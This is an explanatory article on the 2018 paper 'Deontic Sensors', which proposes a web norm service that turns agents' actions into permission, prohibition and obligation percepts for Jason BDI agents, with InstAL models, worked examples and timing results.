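# Deontic Sensors: Padget, De Vos and Page on letting software agents perceive norms

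## What the paper proposed and the ideas behind it

*Deontic Sensors*, a seven-page paper by Julian Padget, Marina De Vos and Charlie Ann Page of the University of Bath, appeared in the proceedings of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, held in Stockholm in July 2018. It is about how software agents, programs that pursue goals with some independence, can find out what the rules around them require. It proposes moving that work into a separate web service. The software that runs the agents reports their actions to the service, which applies a set of rules to each action and returns what those rules now permit, forbid or require. The agents receive this alongside everything else they learn about their surroundings. "Deontic" comes from deontic logic, the logic of permission, prohibition and obligation, which the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright set out in 1951.

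### Agents, norms and institutions

An agent receives information about its environment as percepts, which it uses to choose its next action. An agent platform is the software that runs a group of agents and their shared environment. Padget, De Vos and Page built their example on Jason, a platform whose users program agents in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). Beliefs are the information the agent holds, desires are its goals, and intentions are the plans it has committed to.

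A tutorial by Boissier, Bordini and colleagues (2015), *Multi-Agent Oriented Programming (with JaCaMo)*, includes a small example of a BDI agent in an auction for building work, where the lowest price wins. One company's agent begins with the belief that its price is 300. One of its plans starts whenever a percept reports a new current bid. If the company is not already winning and 300 is below the current bid, the agent bids 300. The plan doesn't check whether the company is allowed to bid, so an unlicensed builder's agent would behave the same way.

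Norms fill that gap by stating what an agent must, may or must not do in a given context. De Vos (2025), in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, gives a fishing limit as one example. If the sea holds an estimated *x* tonnes of fish and the stock needs *y* tonnes to stay viable, each fisherman should catch less than (*x* − *y*) divided by the number of fishermen. In this literature, an institution is a set of norms that work together towards some goal, a term researchers took from social scientists such as Douglass North and Elinor Ostrom. De Vos reserves the word "organisation" for a concrete group of people working together, which is one instance of an institution. For example, the rules of an auction are an institution, and an auction house that runs its sales by them is an organisation.

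To connect norms to events, the Bath group relies on the philosopher John Searle's distinction between brute facts, which anyone can observe in the world, and institutional facts, which hold only under a set of rules. A counts-as rule links the two. In De Vos's general form, doing X in environment A counts as doing Y in environment B if and only if condition Z holds. At an auction, for example, saying "aye" counts as offering to buy the goods at the current price. A microphone could pick up the word but not the offer, which exists only because the auction has rules. The same word spoken in the street commits the speaker to nothing. Condition Z specifies the context, for instance that the bidding is still open.

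### The sensor is the norm service

Padget, De Vos and Page define a deontic sensor as a transducer, a device that converts one kind of signal into another. It takes in brute facts and outputs institutional facts. The name can mislead because, unlike a robot's camera, a deontic sensor is not part of any agent. It is the norm service itself, which runs outside the agents and monitors their actions, and the agents perceive its output.

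Padget, De Vos and Page also give "deontic sensor" a narrower, technical definition. An institutional model is an institution in a form that a program can run, and a deontic sensor is that model with particular names and values filled in. One model of auction rules could therefore yield a separate sensor for each sale. Several sensors can watch the same agents at once, and since each applies its own institution's rules, one may report an action as permitted while another reports it as prohibited. Other agents may also learn that an agent has broken a norm and decide to respond.

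The sensor never intervenes. The authors insist that institutions in their design are observers, and that agents choose what to do with the interpretations they receive. An agent that perceives a prohibition can still perform the action, and it will ignore the percept if its programmer never wrote a plan for prohibitions.

*A Framework for Programming Norm-Aware Multi-Agent Systems*, by Dybalova, Testerink and colleagues, offers terms that help to place this choice. Designers can put norms inside the agents, as when an engineer programs a self-driving car never to exceed the speed limit, or outside them, in components that check behaviour, as roadside cameras do. Outside components can either regiment a norm by making violation impossible (closing a lane) or enforce it by allowing violations and imposing a sanction (a fine). Dybalova and colleagues point out that regimentation is not always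 available, since nobody can realistically put speed bumps on a motorway. In these terms, a deontic sensor is an outside component that detects and reports, as a camera does, but leaves any penalty to somebody else. Padget, De Vos and Page acknowledge that a designer could use its reports to block actions, but the pattern does not require this.

### Why existing platforms were not enough

In 2018 most agent platforms either had no means of reasoning about norms, as with Jason, or had one built in. Padget (2019), in *Representing and reasoning about policy for agent-based simulation*, called the result "AI software siloes", in which agents, environment and sometimes institutions came as a single package that users had to take whole. *Deontic Sensors* describes the problems this caused. Users could not easily run the norm component alone or replace it. Norms written for one platform were usually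 of no use on another. Outsiders had little means of checking how a platform represented its norms or reasoned about them, so they had little reason to trust its answers.

The best-known built-in system was AMELI, from the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute near Barcelona. In *AMELI*, Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004) gave every agent a "governor", a piece of software through which all its messages had to pass. When an agent tried to speak, its governor forwarded the message to a manager responsible for that conversation, which compared it with the protocol. Valid messages went on to their recipients, but if a message was invalid, it was blocked and the governor told the agent that the action had failed. In the paper's example, a buyer called BIGWire tries to bid for 0 units at 18 euros and the system rejects the bid. This is pure regimentation, but governors also did something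 closer to the later Bath idea. They kept a list of each agent's outstanding obligations, such as paying for goods after an offer had gone through, and told the agent when the list changed.

Padget, De Vos and Page object that the norms in such platforms appear to be out of reach for any agent not written for the platform. This is too strong for AMELI, which Esteva and colleagues designed to accept agents in any programming language, so long as they could open a communication channel to a governor. However, AMELI checked norms inside the same software that carried the messages, so a developer could not separate the checking and attach it to a different platform.

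JaCaMo took a less restrictive route. Boissier, Bordini and colleagues explain in *Multi-agent Oriented Programming with JaCaMo* (2013) that it joins three older systems: Jason for agents, CArtAgO for the environment and Moise for organisations. Norms in Moise attach to roles, so whoever takes the role of bricklayer in the house-building example is obliged to lay the floors and build the walls. CArtAgO supplies "artifacts", shared objects that agents can use and observe, and some of these display the state of the organisation. JaCaMo agents could therefore already perceive facts about roles and duties. The platform also had its own counts-as rules. In the tutorial by Boissier and colleagues, when an auction closes, its winner counts as holding the matching contractor's role. JaCaMo thus already contained much of the idea of a deontic sensor. The Bath authors objected to the lack of access,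 since other software apparently could not call on JaCaMo's norm component over the web.

Two projects had tried web services before. ALIVE arranged its system in three levels, with web services at the bottom, agents coordinating them in the middle, and an organisation on top with norms attached to its roles. In THOMAS, agents acted by sending service requests, and the platform processed the norms with a rule engine. By 2018 nobody maintained ALIVE, and THOMAS's organisational features survived only inside another platform, Magentix2, which had dropped the web services. Padget, De Vos and Page suggest this may hold a lesson about the older, heavier style of web service that both projects used. They are right to be cautious, because research software is often abandoned for reasons unrelated to its architecture.

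The nearest model for the pattern came from work that did not deal with norms. Behrens, Hindriks and Dix (2010), in *Towards an environment interface standard for agent platforms*, had noticed that research groups were each writing their own connector between agents and the same video game, Unreal Tournament 2004, and sharing little code. Their Environment Interface Standard defined a common Java interface for actions and percepts, so that an environment's programmer could write the connection once for every platform that supported the standard. The deontic sensor applies the same reasoning to institutions but fixes less in advance. Behrens and colleagues specified the exact functions each side must implement, whereas Padget, De Vos and Page offer a pattern that describes in general terms which web resources should exist and what a client can do with them, and leave the data formats to the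 implementer.

### What earlier work had already done

The idea of feeding norms to BDI agents while they run was about seven years old by then, and two of the 2018 authors had helped to develop it. Balke, De Vos and colleagues (2011), in *Normative Run-Time Reasoning for Institutionally-Situated BDI Agents*, studied mobile phones that save battery power by each downloading part of a file and sharing it with the others over a local connection that uses less power. The scheme fails if phones receive parts without sharing their own, so the institution required each phone to share in order to receive. In the first model, used to check the rules before deployment, a phone that broke the norm could no longer receive anything. When the researchers adapted this model for a running system, they removed the penalty because they thought it would work only if agents punished themselves. The running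 model only recorded violations, which other agents could take into account in later dealings.

That step from punishing to recording led directly to the observers of 2018. The 2011 system also had a component called the Governor, which tracked the state of each sharing agreement and answered agents' questions about where they stood and what would follow from a possible action. The agents stored the answers as beliefs. Unlike AMELI's governors, the Governor did not block anything. The researchers tied the norm model to Jason through direct system calls and worried that a single Governor could become a bottleneck. The later design addresses these limits in part.

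Two years later, Lee, Li and colleagues (2013), in *Governing Intelligent Virtual Agent Behaviour with Norms*, used institutions to make characters in the virtual world Second Life behave more believably. A Jason agent made each character's decisions, and an institution observed events and sent the agents permissions and obligations, which they received as percepts. In one scenario, characters wait in a queue, and when an elderly or disabled person arrives, those waiting are obliged to make room at the front. An agent could ignore the obligation and risk a sanction. Lee and colleagues noted that if agents automatically adopted every obligation as a goal, the system would amount to regimentation again. The components communicated by publishing messages to streams and subscribing to them, so they could run on different machines and a developer could swap one virtual world for another.

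Dybalova and colleagues at Nottingham and Utrecht reached a similar design at about the same time. Their system sent norms to BDI agents as events through a shared data store, and each agent weighed the sanction for a violation against its own goals. A truck in their location-based game might enter a forbidden area if the trip was worth more to it than the 500 points it would lose.

"Deontic Sensors" introduced a general web pattern in 2018, describing how any platform that can make ordinary web requests could use any norm reasoner that someone has published as a service. Normative percepts and the separation of norms from agents already existed, but earlier systems had each joined particular components by particular means. Padget, De Vos and Page then built one instance of the pattern, connecting Jason to InstAL, their group's language for writing institutions.

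### What the authors claim for it

Padget, De Vos and Page attribute six benefits to the pattern. They present the first two as consequences of the design but are more tentative about the other four, writing that published norm services could "open routes" to them or lay foundations for them.

- Loose coupling: the agent platform and the norm service can each work without knowledge of how the other works inside, so a developer can replace either one by changing only the code that connects them.
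- Norms for platforms that lack them: a platform such as Jason can acquire normative reasoning from outside. The authors add the converse, that developers of a platform with built-in norms could separate out that component and offer it to others.
- Re-use: an institution that someone has modelled once can serve many systems.
- Certification: because the norm service stands apart from the agents, a third party could examine it and vouch for its answers.
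- Trust: users would have grounds to rely on norm reasoning that they can find, inspect and verify. Padget's list of benefits in the 2019 talk includes decoupling, re-use, certification and wider access, but not this one.
- Access for non-specialists: people who do not build agent systems, including people outside AI, could put questions to a norm service on demand.

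## Writing norms as a model that a program can run

Before agents can use a web service to find out what the rules require, someone has to write those rules in a form that a program can run. The Bath group uses InstAL, the Institutional Action Language, which Owen Cliffe first described in full in a 2007 doctoral thesis. InstAL was originally meant for checking a set of rules before anyone used them. In *InstAL*, Padget, Elakehal and colleagues (2016) describe the language as it stood two years before *Deontic Sensors*.

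### Events, fluents and rules

An InstAL model keeps a list of facts and updates it whenever something happens. Each fact, called a fluent, is true while it is on the list and false otherwise. The list at any moment is the institution's state. In the water-treatment policy from Padget's 2019 talk, for example, one fluent records that a batch of waste water is high in mercury and another that a factory has a contract with a treatment plant.

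Events come in two main kinds. Exogenous events happen outside the model, as when a plant discharges a batch. Institutional events exist only inside it, as when that discharge counts as a proper one. Each step starts with a single exogenous event, so two simultaneous actions have to reach the model in some order. Four kinds of rule then determine what follows:

- "Generates" rules are InstAL's counts-as rules. They turn one event into another, often on a condition: a discharge generates a proper discharge if the plant has treated the batch.
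- "Initiates" rules add a fluent to the state when an event occurs.
- "Terminates" rules remove one.
- "When" rules define non-inertial fluents, which hold only while their condition does. In a model of public tendering, an agent is in violation when it is both a bidder and the body requesting bids. The fluent disappears once the agent gives up either role.

Fluents that an "initiates" rule adds are inertial: they stay in the state until a "terminates" rule removes them. *Governing Governance* (2017), a thesis on the formal analysis of institutions, calls this the common-sense law of inertia. The designer doesn't have to restate unchanged facts at every step, but has to remember to terminate each fact that should end.

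### Permission, power and obligation

Some fluents represent norms. A permission fluent means that an event can occur without breaking a rule. If the event occurs without permission, the model generates a violation event. An event can have an effect within the institution only if it has a power fluent.

The tendering example in InstAL's *Guide* shows why a designer needs to model both permission and power. When the deadline for bids passes, one rule withdraws the bidders' permission to submit and their power to make a submission count. A bidder who submits late therefore commits a violation, and the institution records no bid. If the designer had withdrawn only the permission, the late bid would still be a violation, but it would enter the competition.

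Other norm languages also separate permission from power. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025), a paper on the language eFLINT, notes that an actor may lack permission and still have power. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (2026) instead uses power only to judge whether an action was legitimate. The action changes the institution's state whether or not the agent had the power, so a late bid would be recorded, but as illegitimate.

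An obligation, written obl(*e*, *d*, *v*), means that event *e* should happen before event *d*, or else violation *v* occurs. The deadline is an event because InstAL has no clock. If bids close at noon on Friday, an outside program must send a "submissions due" event at that time. If it doesn't, the deadline never passes and no bid counts as late. Padget and colleagues admit that modellers find this frustrating at first, but argue that it makes them identify the events that matter.

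### From InstAL to answer sets

A compiler translates InstAL into AnsProlog, a language for answer set programming. The programmer writes facts and rules, and a solver finds every consistent set of conclusions that follows from them. Each set is called an answer set. The Bath group uses the solver clingo.

De Vos gives a rule about sales in both forms. In InstAL, with S for the seller and B for the buyer, it reads:

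```
sale(S,B) generates intSale(S,B)
    if hasGood(S), hasMoney(B);
```

The translation is longer:

```
occurred(intSale(S,B), I) :-
    occurred(sale(S,B), I),
    holdsat(hasGood(S), I),
    holdsat(hasMoney(B), I),
    holdsat(pow(legal, intSale(S,B)), I),
    instant(I), agent(S), agent(B).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", the commas mean "and", and I is the number of the step. An institutional sale occurs at step I if an actual sale occurs at that step, the seller has the goods, the buyer has the money, and the institution called "legal" gives the sale power. The compiler added the condition about power, which the InstAL rule leaves unstated. It added none about permission, so a forbidden sale would still count as a sale. (The *Guide* still has a sentence requiring permission as well, next to a note that the passage needs revision for new semantics.)

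Another of De Vos's rules starts a contract between the two parties when a sale occurs. The exogenous event `sale` triggers the rule, not the institutional event `intSale`, and the translated rule has no condition about goods, money or power. The model would therefore record a contract even if the seller had nothing to sell. That may be deliberate, since people do sign contracts they can't fulfil, but it may also be a slip, because the state normally changes only in response to an institutional event.

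Next, the solver grounds the rules by replacing their variables with actual names. With three agents, the sale rule has nine possible copies at each step, including three in which an agent sells to itself. The solver then works out the states that follow from a sequence of observed events. Corapi, Russo and colleagues explain in *Normative design using inductive learning* (2011) that a complete sequence produces exactly one answer set, and that the work grows in proportion to the number of steps.

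### The water-treatment policy, event by event

Padget's example has two factories (i1 and i2), two treatment plants, two batches of waste water (m1 and m2) and one treatment. At the start, m2 is high in mercury and i1 has a contract with plant 1. Factory i1 must also inform plant 1 about a batch before releasing it there. Padget wrote this obligation with a variable for the batch, so grounding produces one obligation for m1 and another for m2.

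Eight events follow. The table is based on the diagram of states in the talk, because the slides show only some of the rules.

| Step | Observed action | What it counts as | Change in the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | i1 informs plant 1 about m2 | Informing | i1 has informed plant 1; the obligation for m2 ends |
| 2 | i1 releases m2 to plant 1 | Release | None |
| 3 | Plant 1 receives m2 | Receipt | Plant 1 is treating m2; the record of informing ends |
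| 4 | Plant 1 performs the treatment on m2 | Treatment | Plant 1 has treated m2 and is no longer treating it |
| 5 | Plant 1 discharges m2 | Proper discharge and illegal discharge | Discharge of m2 illegal because of high mercury |
| 6 | i2 releases m1 to plant 2 | Release and uncontracted release | None |
| 7 | Plant 2 receives m1 | Receipt | Plant 2 is treating m1 |
| 8 | Plant 2 discharges m1 | Illegal discharge | Discharge of m1 illegal because untreated |

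The obligation to inform plant 1 about m1 still holds in the final state. Its deadline is i1's release of m1 to that plant, which never happens because i2 releases m1 to plant 2 instead. The obligation is therefore never violated.

At step 5, the discharge of m2 counts as both proper and illegal. One rule makes it proper because plant 1 treated m2, and another makes it illegal because m2 is high in mercury. The treatment did not remove the fluent for high mercury. At step 8, the discharge of m1 counts only as illegal, because nobody has treated m1. In both cases, a further rule adds a fluent that records the reason.

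The violation at step 6 leaves no such record, and the state is the same before and after it. A program that read only the states would miss it, because a violation lasts for one step unless a rule adds a fluent to record it. The slides omit the rule behind this violation, but the likely cause is that i2 has no contract with plant 2.

The final state also lists plant 2 as still treating m1, although the plant has already discharged it. It still lists m2 as treated at plant 1 because the rule that clears this fluent on discharge excludes batches high in mercury. Neither leftover matters here, but a later rule about how many batches a plant is treating would count m1 by mistake.

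Adding a name can also change the policy. Under one rule, a discharge is illegal if the plant has not given the batch "Treatment", which is a variable. If the compiler handles this variable as it handles the seller and buyer, a second treatment on the list would produce a second copy of the rule, and plants would have to apply both treatments to every batch. Padget's list has only one treatment, so the problem doesn't arise.

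The talk also includes part of the solver's raw output, which seems to come from a different version of the model, since its release events don't specify a plant. In that output, i1's release of m2 triggers a violation for failure to inform, although i1 had informed plant 1 one step earlier and the obligation was no longer in force. The diagram doesn't show this violation. An agent that received the raw output would be wrongly told that i1 had broken the rule.

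### Prohibition as missing permission

InstAL has fluents for permission and obligation but none for prohibition. Padget and colleagues instead regard any event without permission as prohibited. A variant called ESI can express a ban directly, as an obligation not to do something. *Deontic Sensors* lists prohibitions among the percepts that agents receive, and defines a prohibition as the negation of a permission. A service built on InstAL can produce these percepts by checking the events that a model declares and reporting those without a permission.

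This assumes that the designer has listed every permission that should exist. If the designer forgets one, the agents perceive a ban that nobody intended and can't tell it from a deliberate one. The assumption suits a tendering procedure, whose rules specify who may do what at each stage. It suits general law less well, since people are usually free to do whatever the law does not forbid.

The water-treatment model seems to contain the opposite error. After plant 1 has treated m2, the raw output lists a permission for the plant to discharge that batch, even though the rules make the discharge illegal because of the mercury. A plant that relied on its permissions would discharge the batch and find out afterwards that it had committed a violation. This happens because Padget expressed the ban as a rule that generates a violation and did not also withdraw the permission. The violation rule usefully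 names the offence, and the rules that follow it let the model record the reason too. To warn the plant in advance, the designer would also need to withdraw the permission.

### Checking the model before and during use

Errors like these are a reason to test a model before agents depend on it. Cliffe, De Vos and Padget argued in *Answer set programming for representing and reasoning about virtual institutions* (2007) that institutions would be really useful only if designers could prove that certain properties hold in all possible encounters. InstAL lets designers check properties at design time. The designer leaves the sequence of events open and uses clingo to search for one that breaks a desired property, such as one in which a plant discharges an untreated batch without a violation. If no answer set exists, the property holds for every sequence of the chosen length.

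InstAL helps designers write a model but not query it, so Hopton, Cliffe and colleagues (2010) created a separate query language, InstQL.

The difficulty is the number of sequences. With the names Padget uses, the five kinds of action in the example give 32 possible events, and more than a trillion sequences of eight events. The solver does not have to list them one at a time, but Padget and colleagues warn that the number of answer sets can grow exponentially with the number of events unless the designer adds constraints. The designer also has to fix the number of steps in advance, so a check of eight-step sequences does not cover what could happen at the ninth step.

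At run time the task is much smaller, because the service gives the model one event and gets back one new state. Both uses rely on the same rules, so a designer can check the program that will later run. If the designer skips that check, a fault will show up only when some agent's actions lead to it, because the running model processes events one at a time.

### One institution or several

A designer can put all the norms into one institution or divide them among several. De Vos favours smaller institutions as easier to analyse and re-use. Padget and colleagues split their tendering example into four institutions, for publication, review, decision and notification. A fifth, called a bridge institution, connects them, so that when submissions close in one, the review starts in the next. The designer must explicitly give each institution the power to cause events in another.

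Separate institutions can conflict. Padget and colleagues call the conflict weak when a fact is true in one institution and false in another, and strong when one obliges an agent to do something that another does not permit. An agent in a strong conflict will break a norm whatever it does. Because a missing permission counts as a prohibition, a permission left out by mistake can also look like a strong conflict. The Bath group was developing tools that find conflicts and use machine learning on logical rules to propose small revisions, but a person still has to choose among the proposals.

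### Actions that the model cannot see

A model interprets only the events and names its author gave it. *Deontic Sensors* notes that the platform's vocabulary for actions has to overlap with the institution's. If a third plant opened and nobody added its name to the model, no copy of the discharge rules would mention it, and it could discharge untreated water without any violation being recorded. The same would happen if the platform reported a "dump" where the model uses "discharge". In either case, agents would not be told of a violation, just as when everyone obeys the rules.

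Design-time checking would not help, because the solver builds its sequences only from the names it is given. Such checking also cannot show whether the rules match the policy they are meant to represent. Padget told the 2019 audience that each model is "just another program" in which "illegalDischarge" is only a string whose meaning depends on the programmer's reading of the policy. Someone who knows the policy has to compare it with the code, but Padget and colleagues concede that writing InstAL takes substantial knowledge of logic, which few waste water experts are likely to have.

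## Connecting the norm service to agents

A running model of the norms has to receive the agents' actions, and its conclusions have to reach the agents. In *Deontic Sensors*, the agent platform handles both transfers. The agents never contact the service and don't need to know that it exists.

Suppose a software agent runs the plant that discharged the high-mercury batch in Padget's example. One round goes as follows:

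1. The agent decides to discharge the batch, and the platform carries out the action in the shared environment.
2. The platform reports the action to the service.
3. The service applies the institution's rules and produces a new institutional state, in which the discharge is illegal because of the mercury.
4. The platform reads this result and publishes it in a form that its agents can perceive.
5. The agents receive it with their other percepts and choose their next actions.

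An agent receives the interpretation after the water has left the plant, so to avoid a violation it has to use what it learned in earlier rounds or ask about an action before taking it.

### Four web operations

Steps 2 and 4 are ordinary web requests. Every model, instance and query has its own web address. A client, usually the platform, creates one by sending data in a POST request and reads a result with a GET request.

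| Operation | Request | What the client sends | What it gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a model | `POST /model/` | The institution's rules | The address `/model/X` |
| Create an instance | `POST /model/X/instance/` | Names and values | An address ending in `/instance/Y` |
| Submit a query | `POST /model/X/instance/Y/query/` | One or more events | An address ending in `/query/Z` |
| Read the output | `GET /model/X/instance/Y/query/Z/output` | Nothing further | The institution's interpretation |

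The platform creates the model and the instance during set-up, then submits a query and reads its output for each action. An institution's designer can use the same four operations to test a model without any agents.

An instance has a fixed list of names. If a third treatment plant opens, the platform has to create a new instance with a longer list and carry the current facts over to it. Padget, De Vos and Page intend the pattern for open systems, which agents can join and leave, so a busy system might have to do this often.

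### Keeping track of the current state

The service is stateless, following a common rule in web design, so it does not store a client's progress between requests. It can produce any number of institutional states, but only the platform keeps track of which one is current.

This makes hypothetical queries possible. The platform can submit an action that nobody has taken and read what would follow. This would help the plant that had a misleading permission to discharge the high-mercury batch. If the plant's agent asked before discharging it, the answer would include the violation.

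The service handles real and hypothetical actions in the same way, so a platform that confused the two would continue from the wrong state. Its agents would then perceive the results of a discharge that never happened, and the error would last because most facts in an InstAL model stay true until a rule ends them. When two agents act at once, the platform also has to submit their actions one after the other, starting the second query from the result of the first. If it submitted both from the same starting state, it would get two new states, each leaving out one of the actions.

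A hypothetical answer is correct only if no other agent changes the situation first. A bidder may learn that it can submit a bid, but the deadline may pass before it does.

Agents may also want to ask about a whole sequence of actions, or about how to reach a particular state, such as one in which a discharge is legal. Not every norm service can answer such questions. An agent that asks them must also use a language the service accepts, which makes it less independent of the service than an agent that only receives percepts.

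### Three kinds of percept

Padget, De Vos and Page call the running stream of normative information a deontic commentary. It contains three kinds of percept:

- **perm(A)**: the agent may perform action A.
- **pro(A)**: the agent may not perform A.
- **obl(A, [D, V])**: the agent must perform A, possibly before deadline D, or else violation V occurs.

In the tendering example from InstAL's *Guide*, a bidder that registers is then obliged to submit its bid before submissions are due, or a late-submission violation occurs. Without the names of the bidder, bid and tender, the percept for this obligation would be obl(submitBid, [submissionDue, lateSubmission]).

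None of the three kinds of percept reports that a violation has already happened, although the authors expect institutions to identify violations so that other agents can respond. The authors allow developers to use any percept language that suits the purpose, so a developer could add a fourth kind for violations.

### The authors' build

Padget, De Vos and Page built one working version, in which Jason runs the agents and their environment. The norm service is InstAL-REST, which makes InstAL available through the four operations and returns its output as plain text or JSON. A single command starts InstAL-REST along with a web server, a database and a job queue.

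A Java interface called Institutionable connects the norm service to agents. It requires a developer's code to pass the environment's state and actions to the institution and to turn the institution's output into percepts. To produce the percepts, the code also has to infer each pro(A) from a missing permission.

### Alice and her two permits

The authors' example has one agent, Alice, whose goal is to perform an action called simply `action`. Two institutions, a and b, each prohibit it until she has their permit. Alice has three plans for the goal, which apply under these conditions:

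```
+!doAction : perm(action) & not pro(action)
+!doAction : pro(action)[a]
+!doAction : pro(action)[b]
```

The letter in square brackets identifies the institution that a percept came from. In the top plan, Alice performs the action. In each of the others, she applies to the named institution for the permit and then pursues the goal again.

| Stage | Percept from a | Percept from b | Plans that apply | What Alice does |
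|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | pro(action) | pro(action) | Both permit plans | Applies to a |
| After a's permit | perm(action) | pro(action) | The plan for b's permit | Applies to b |
| After b's permit | perm(action) | perm(action) | The plan to act | Performs the action |

At the start, two plans apply, and Jason by default takes the one that comes first in the program.

After the first permit, institution a permits the action and institution b prohibits it. Neither the service nor the platform resolves this conflict. Alice waits because her top plan includes the condition `not pro(action)`, which fails if any institution prohibits the action. The rule that any prohibition overrides a permission is therefore part of Alice's own code. Without that condition, she would act as soon as she had the permit from institution a. Another agent could receive the same percepts and follow only institution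 a.

### How Alice's code could fail

Padget, De Vos and Page report only this successful run. The failures below are inferences from Alice's code, not results of theirs.

If institution a never grants its permit, Alice keeps applying to it and never applies to b. After each application she takes up the goal again, finds the same prohibition and applies once more, and nothing in her code limits the number of attempts. A slow service could also make Alice apply repeatedly until the percept announcing her permit arrives.

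If the service stops sending percepts and Alice has none about the action, none of her plans applies. According to Bordini and Hübner (2010), *Semantics for the Jason Variant of AgentSpeak*, Jason then looks for a plan that the programmer wrote for the failure of that goal, and if there is none, it drops the whole intention. Alice has no such plan, so she would give up and would not try again when the service came back. The same would happen if she started before her first percepts arrived.

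Losing the percepts from only one institution would be worse. Suppose Alice has a's permit and the percepts from b then stop. She perceives one permission and no prohibition, so the top plan applies and she acts without b's permit. Her code treats the absence of a prohibition as consent, although in InstAL an action without permission is prohibited. The condition `perm(action)[a] & perm(action)[b]` would prevent this, but the programmer would need to know in advance which institutions matter.

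An agent whose plans never mention norms, such as the builder's agent in the auction example, would ignore the percepts altogether.

### Weighing norms against goals

Alice always obeys, without considering whether the action is worth a violation. *Engineering norm aware BDI agents*, a 2026 workshop paper, argues that an agent should consider the consequences of violating a norm and the extra actions needed to comply when choosing what to do. Alice would then consider what would follow from acting without a permit and the work of applying for two.

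Earlier work on norms in Jason and similar languages had addressed part of this problem. *Programming norm-aware agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) presented N-2APL, a language whose agents commit to plans that achieve their most important goals and obligations on time while respecting their most important prohibitions. *N-Jason* (Lee, Padget and colleagues, 2014) brought similar reasoning to Jason and let agents follow norms that their programmers had not foreseen.

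When an N-Jason agent perceives an obligation for which it has no plan, it extracts the required action and checks whether it has a plan for a goal of that name. If so, it can use that plan to comply. The agent then has to fit the obligation in with its other intentions, using three numbers for each: a deadline, a priority and the time that the plan takes. An intention is feasible if

*ne* + *et* − *ex* ≤ *dl*

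where *ne* is the time at which it will next run, *et* is the total time it needs, *ex* is the time already spent on it and *dl* is its deadline. The agent considers its intentions from the highest priority to the lowest, keeps each one that it can still fit in, and carries out those it has kept in order of deadline. It keeps a prohibited intention only if its priority is higher than that of every prohibition against it. A goal with priority 20 would therefore override a prohibition with priority 15, and the agent would knowingly break the norm.

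Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that serves beer. At time 100 it starts an order that takes 10 units of time, while another order with priority 10 and a deadline of 130 is waiting. A fire alarm then creates the obligation obl(at(0,0), 115, 100), which means that the robot must be at the exit by time 115, with priority 100. The robot has no plan for fires, but it has one for moving to a given position, which takes 5 units. The obligation therefore goes ahead of the waiting order. If the robot finishes the first order at 110, it reaches the exit at 115, just in time.

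The published example seems to contain a slip. It drops a third order, due by 115, as infeasible, but before the alarm the robot could have fitted in all three orders by serving that one first. Lee and colleagues present the example as an illustration and leave evaluating N-Jason's performance to later work.

An N-Jason agent could not use a deontic sensor's percepts as they stand. In the fire alarm obligation, the deadline is a clock time and the last term is a priority, but InstAL puts events in both places, such as "submissions due" and "late submission", and pro(A) has no priority at all. Someone would have to supply the missing numbers. If the institution set the priorities, it could give every norm 1,000 and outrank all of an agent's own goals. If the agent's programmer set them, the agent could weigh the norms by its own interests, but the programmer would have to know something about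 each norm in advance.

N-Jason also builds the weighing method into the interpreter, the program that runs the agent's code. This lets existing Jason agents respond to norms without new plans, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that programmers can adjust only the numbers, not the strategy. They also warn that the resulting behaviour may surprise the programmer.

### Observing or enforcing

If agents can ignore norms or decide to break them, a service that only observes cannot secure compliance. It can record that a plant has discharged mercury into a river, but this does not remove the mercury.

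Padget, De Vos and Page reply that the service is meant only to inform, but that a platform could use the same information to block actions. The platform could submit each intended action as a hypothetical query and refuse to carry out any that the institution prohibits, much as AMELI's governors block invalid messages.

Blocking also has drawbacks. If the designer forgot a permission, the platform would stop a legitimate action that an agent could still take if it had only been informed of the norms. Blocking also works only for prohibitions. A platform can stop a plant from discharging water by refusing the action, but it cannot make a factory send a required notice that way.

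A designer could also use sanctions, with a rule that obliges an inspector agent to fine any agent that commits a violation. However, the inspector is an agent too and can ignore that obligation unless something else makes it act. Later web designs let the institution's side sanction agents directly.

Padget, De Vos and Page's reply is reasonable for agents whose programmers want them to comply and need to know what the rules require. It does not help with an agent that gains from a violation and faces no penalty when observed. For such agents, the platform or somebody else has to add blocking or sanctions, and the pattern leaves that choice open. The service also receives only the actions that the platform reports, so even a service that a third party had certified as accurate could miss violations that a careless or dishonest platform left out.

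### The missing shared vocabulary

Informing and blocking both depend on the platform, the service and the agent using matching names. The platform's reports have to match the model, and the agent's plans have to match the percepts. In N-Jason, an obligation also has to match the name of one of the agent's own plans. An obligation to "evacuate" would have no effect on a robot whose only relevant plan is called "at", even though the robot could leave the building.

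Padget, De Vos and Page's pattern separates the running of the components but leaves open how to handle the meaning of the data that passes between them. For their own build, they made what they call pragmatic decisions. This limits the re-use they hope for, because each new pairing of a platform with an institution may need its own translation code. Five platforms and five institutions could need 25 translations. With a shared vocabulary, they would need at most ten, one for each platform and each institution.

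Padget, De Vos and Page suggest two possible starting points. One comes from FIPA ACL, a standard language for messages between agents, in which a message's "envelope" specifies the language and vocabulary of its content. The other is an existing web vocabulary for describing physical sensors and their observations.

In 2019 Padget described a further plan for a translator to InstAL from the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a web standard for writing policies. An example request in the talk describes a transfer of personal data from Ireland to the United States, using terms such as "Transfer", "PersonalData" and "Consent" from a vocabulary for regulatory compliance. With such a vocabulary, policy writers and modellers could use the same definitions. A developer would still have to decide which events on a particular platform count as a "Transfer".

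## What the tests showed and how the idea was used later

Padget, De Vos and Page write in *Deontic Sensors* that evaluating a pattern means confirming that someone can put it into practice, here with Jason and InstAL running on separate machines. They first tested the web version, InstAL-REST, with InstAL's own suite of about 1,300 tests, which check the software rather than any particular set of rules.

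### Speed under load

Padget, De Vos and Page then timed the service by sending queries from a laptop to a server over a wide-area network. The server had 12 workers, which are processes that take queries from a shared queue. In one test, the laptop sent a single batch of between 2 and 250 queries. In the other, up to 25 simulated agents sent up to 10 queries each. Each time in the table is the average of 100 runs, measured from when the first query was sent to when the last result arrived. The last column shows the total time divided by the number of queries.

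| Queries in total | Time as one batch | Per query | Simulated agents | Time with agents | Per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.546 | 0.273 | 1 agent, 2 queries | 0.628 | 0.314 |
| 25 | 1.21 | 0.0485 | 5 agents, 5 each | 1.80 | 0.0720 |
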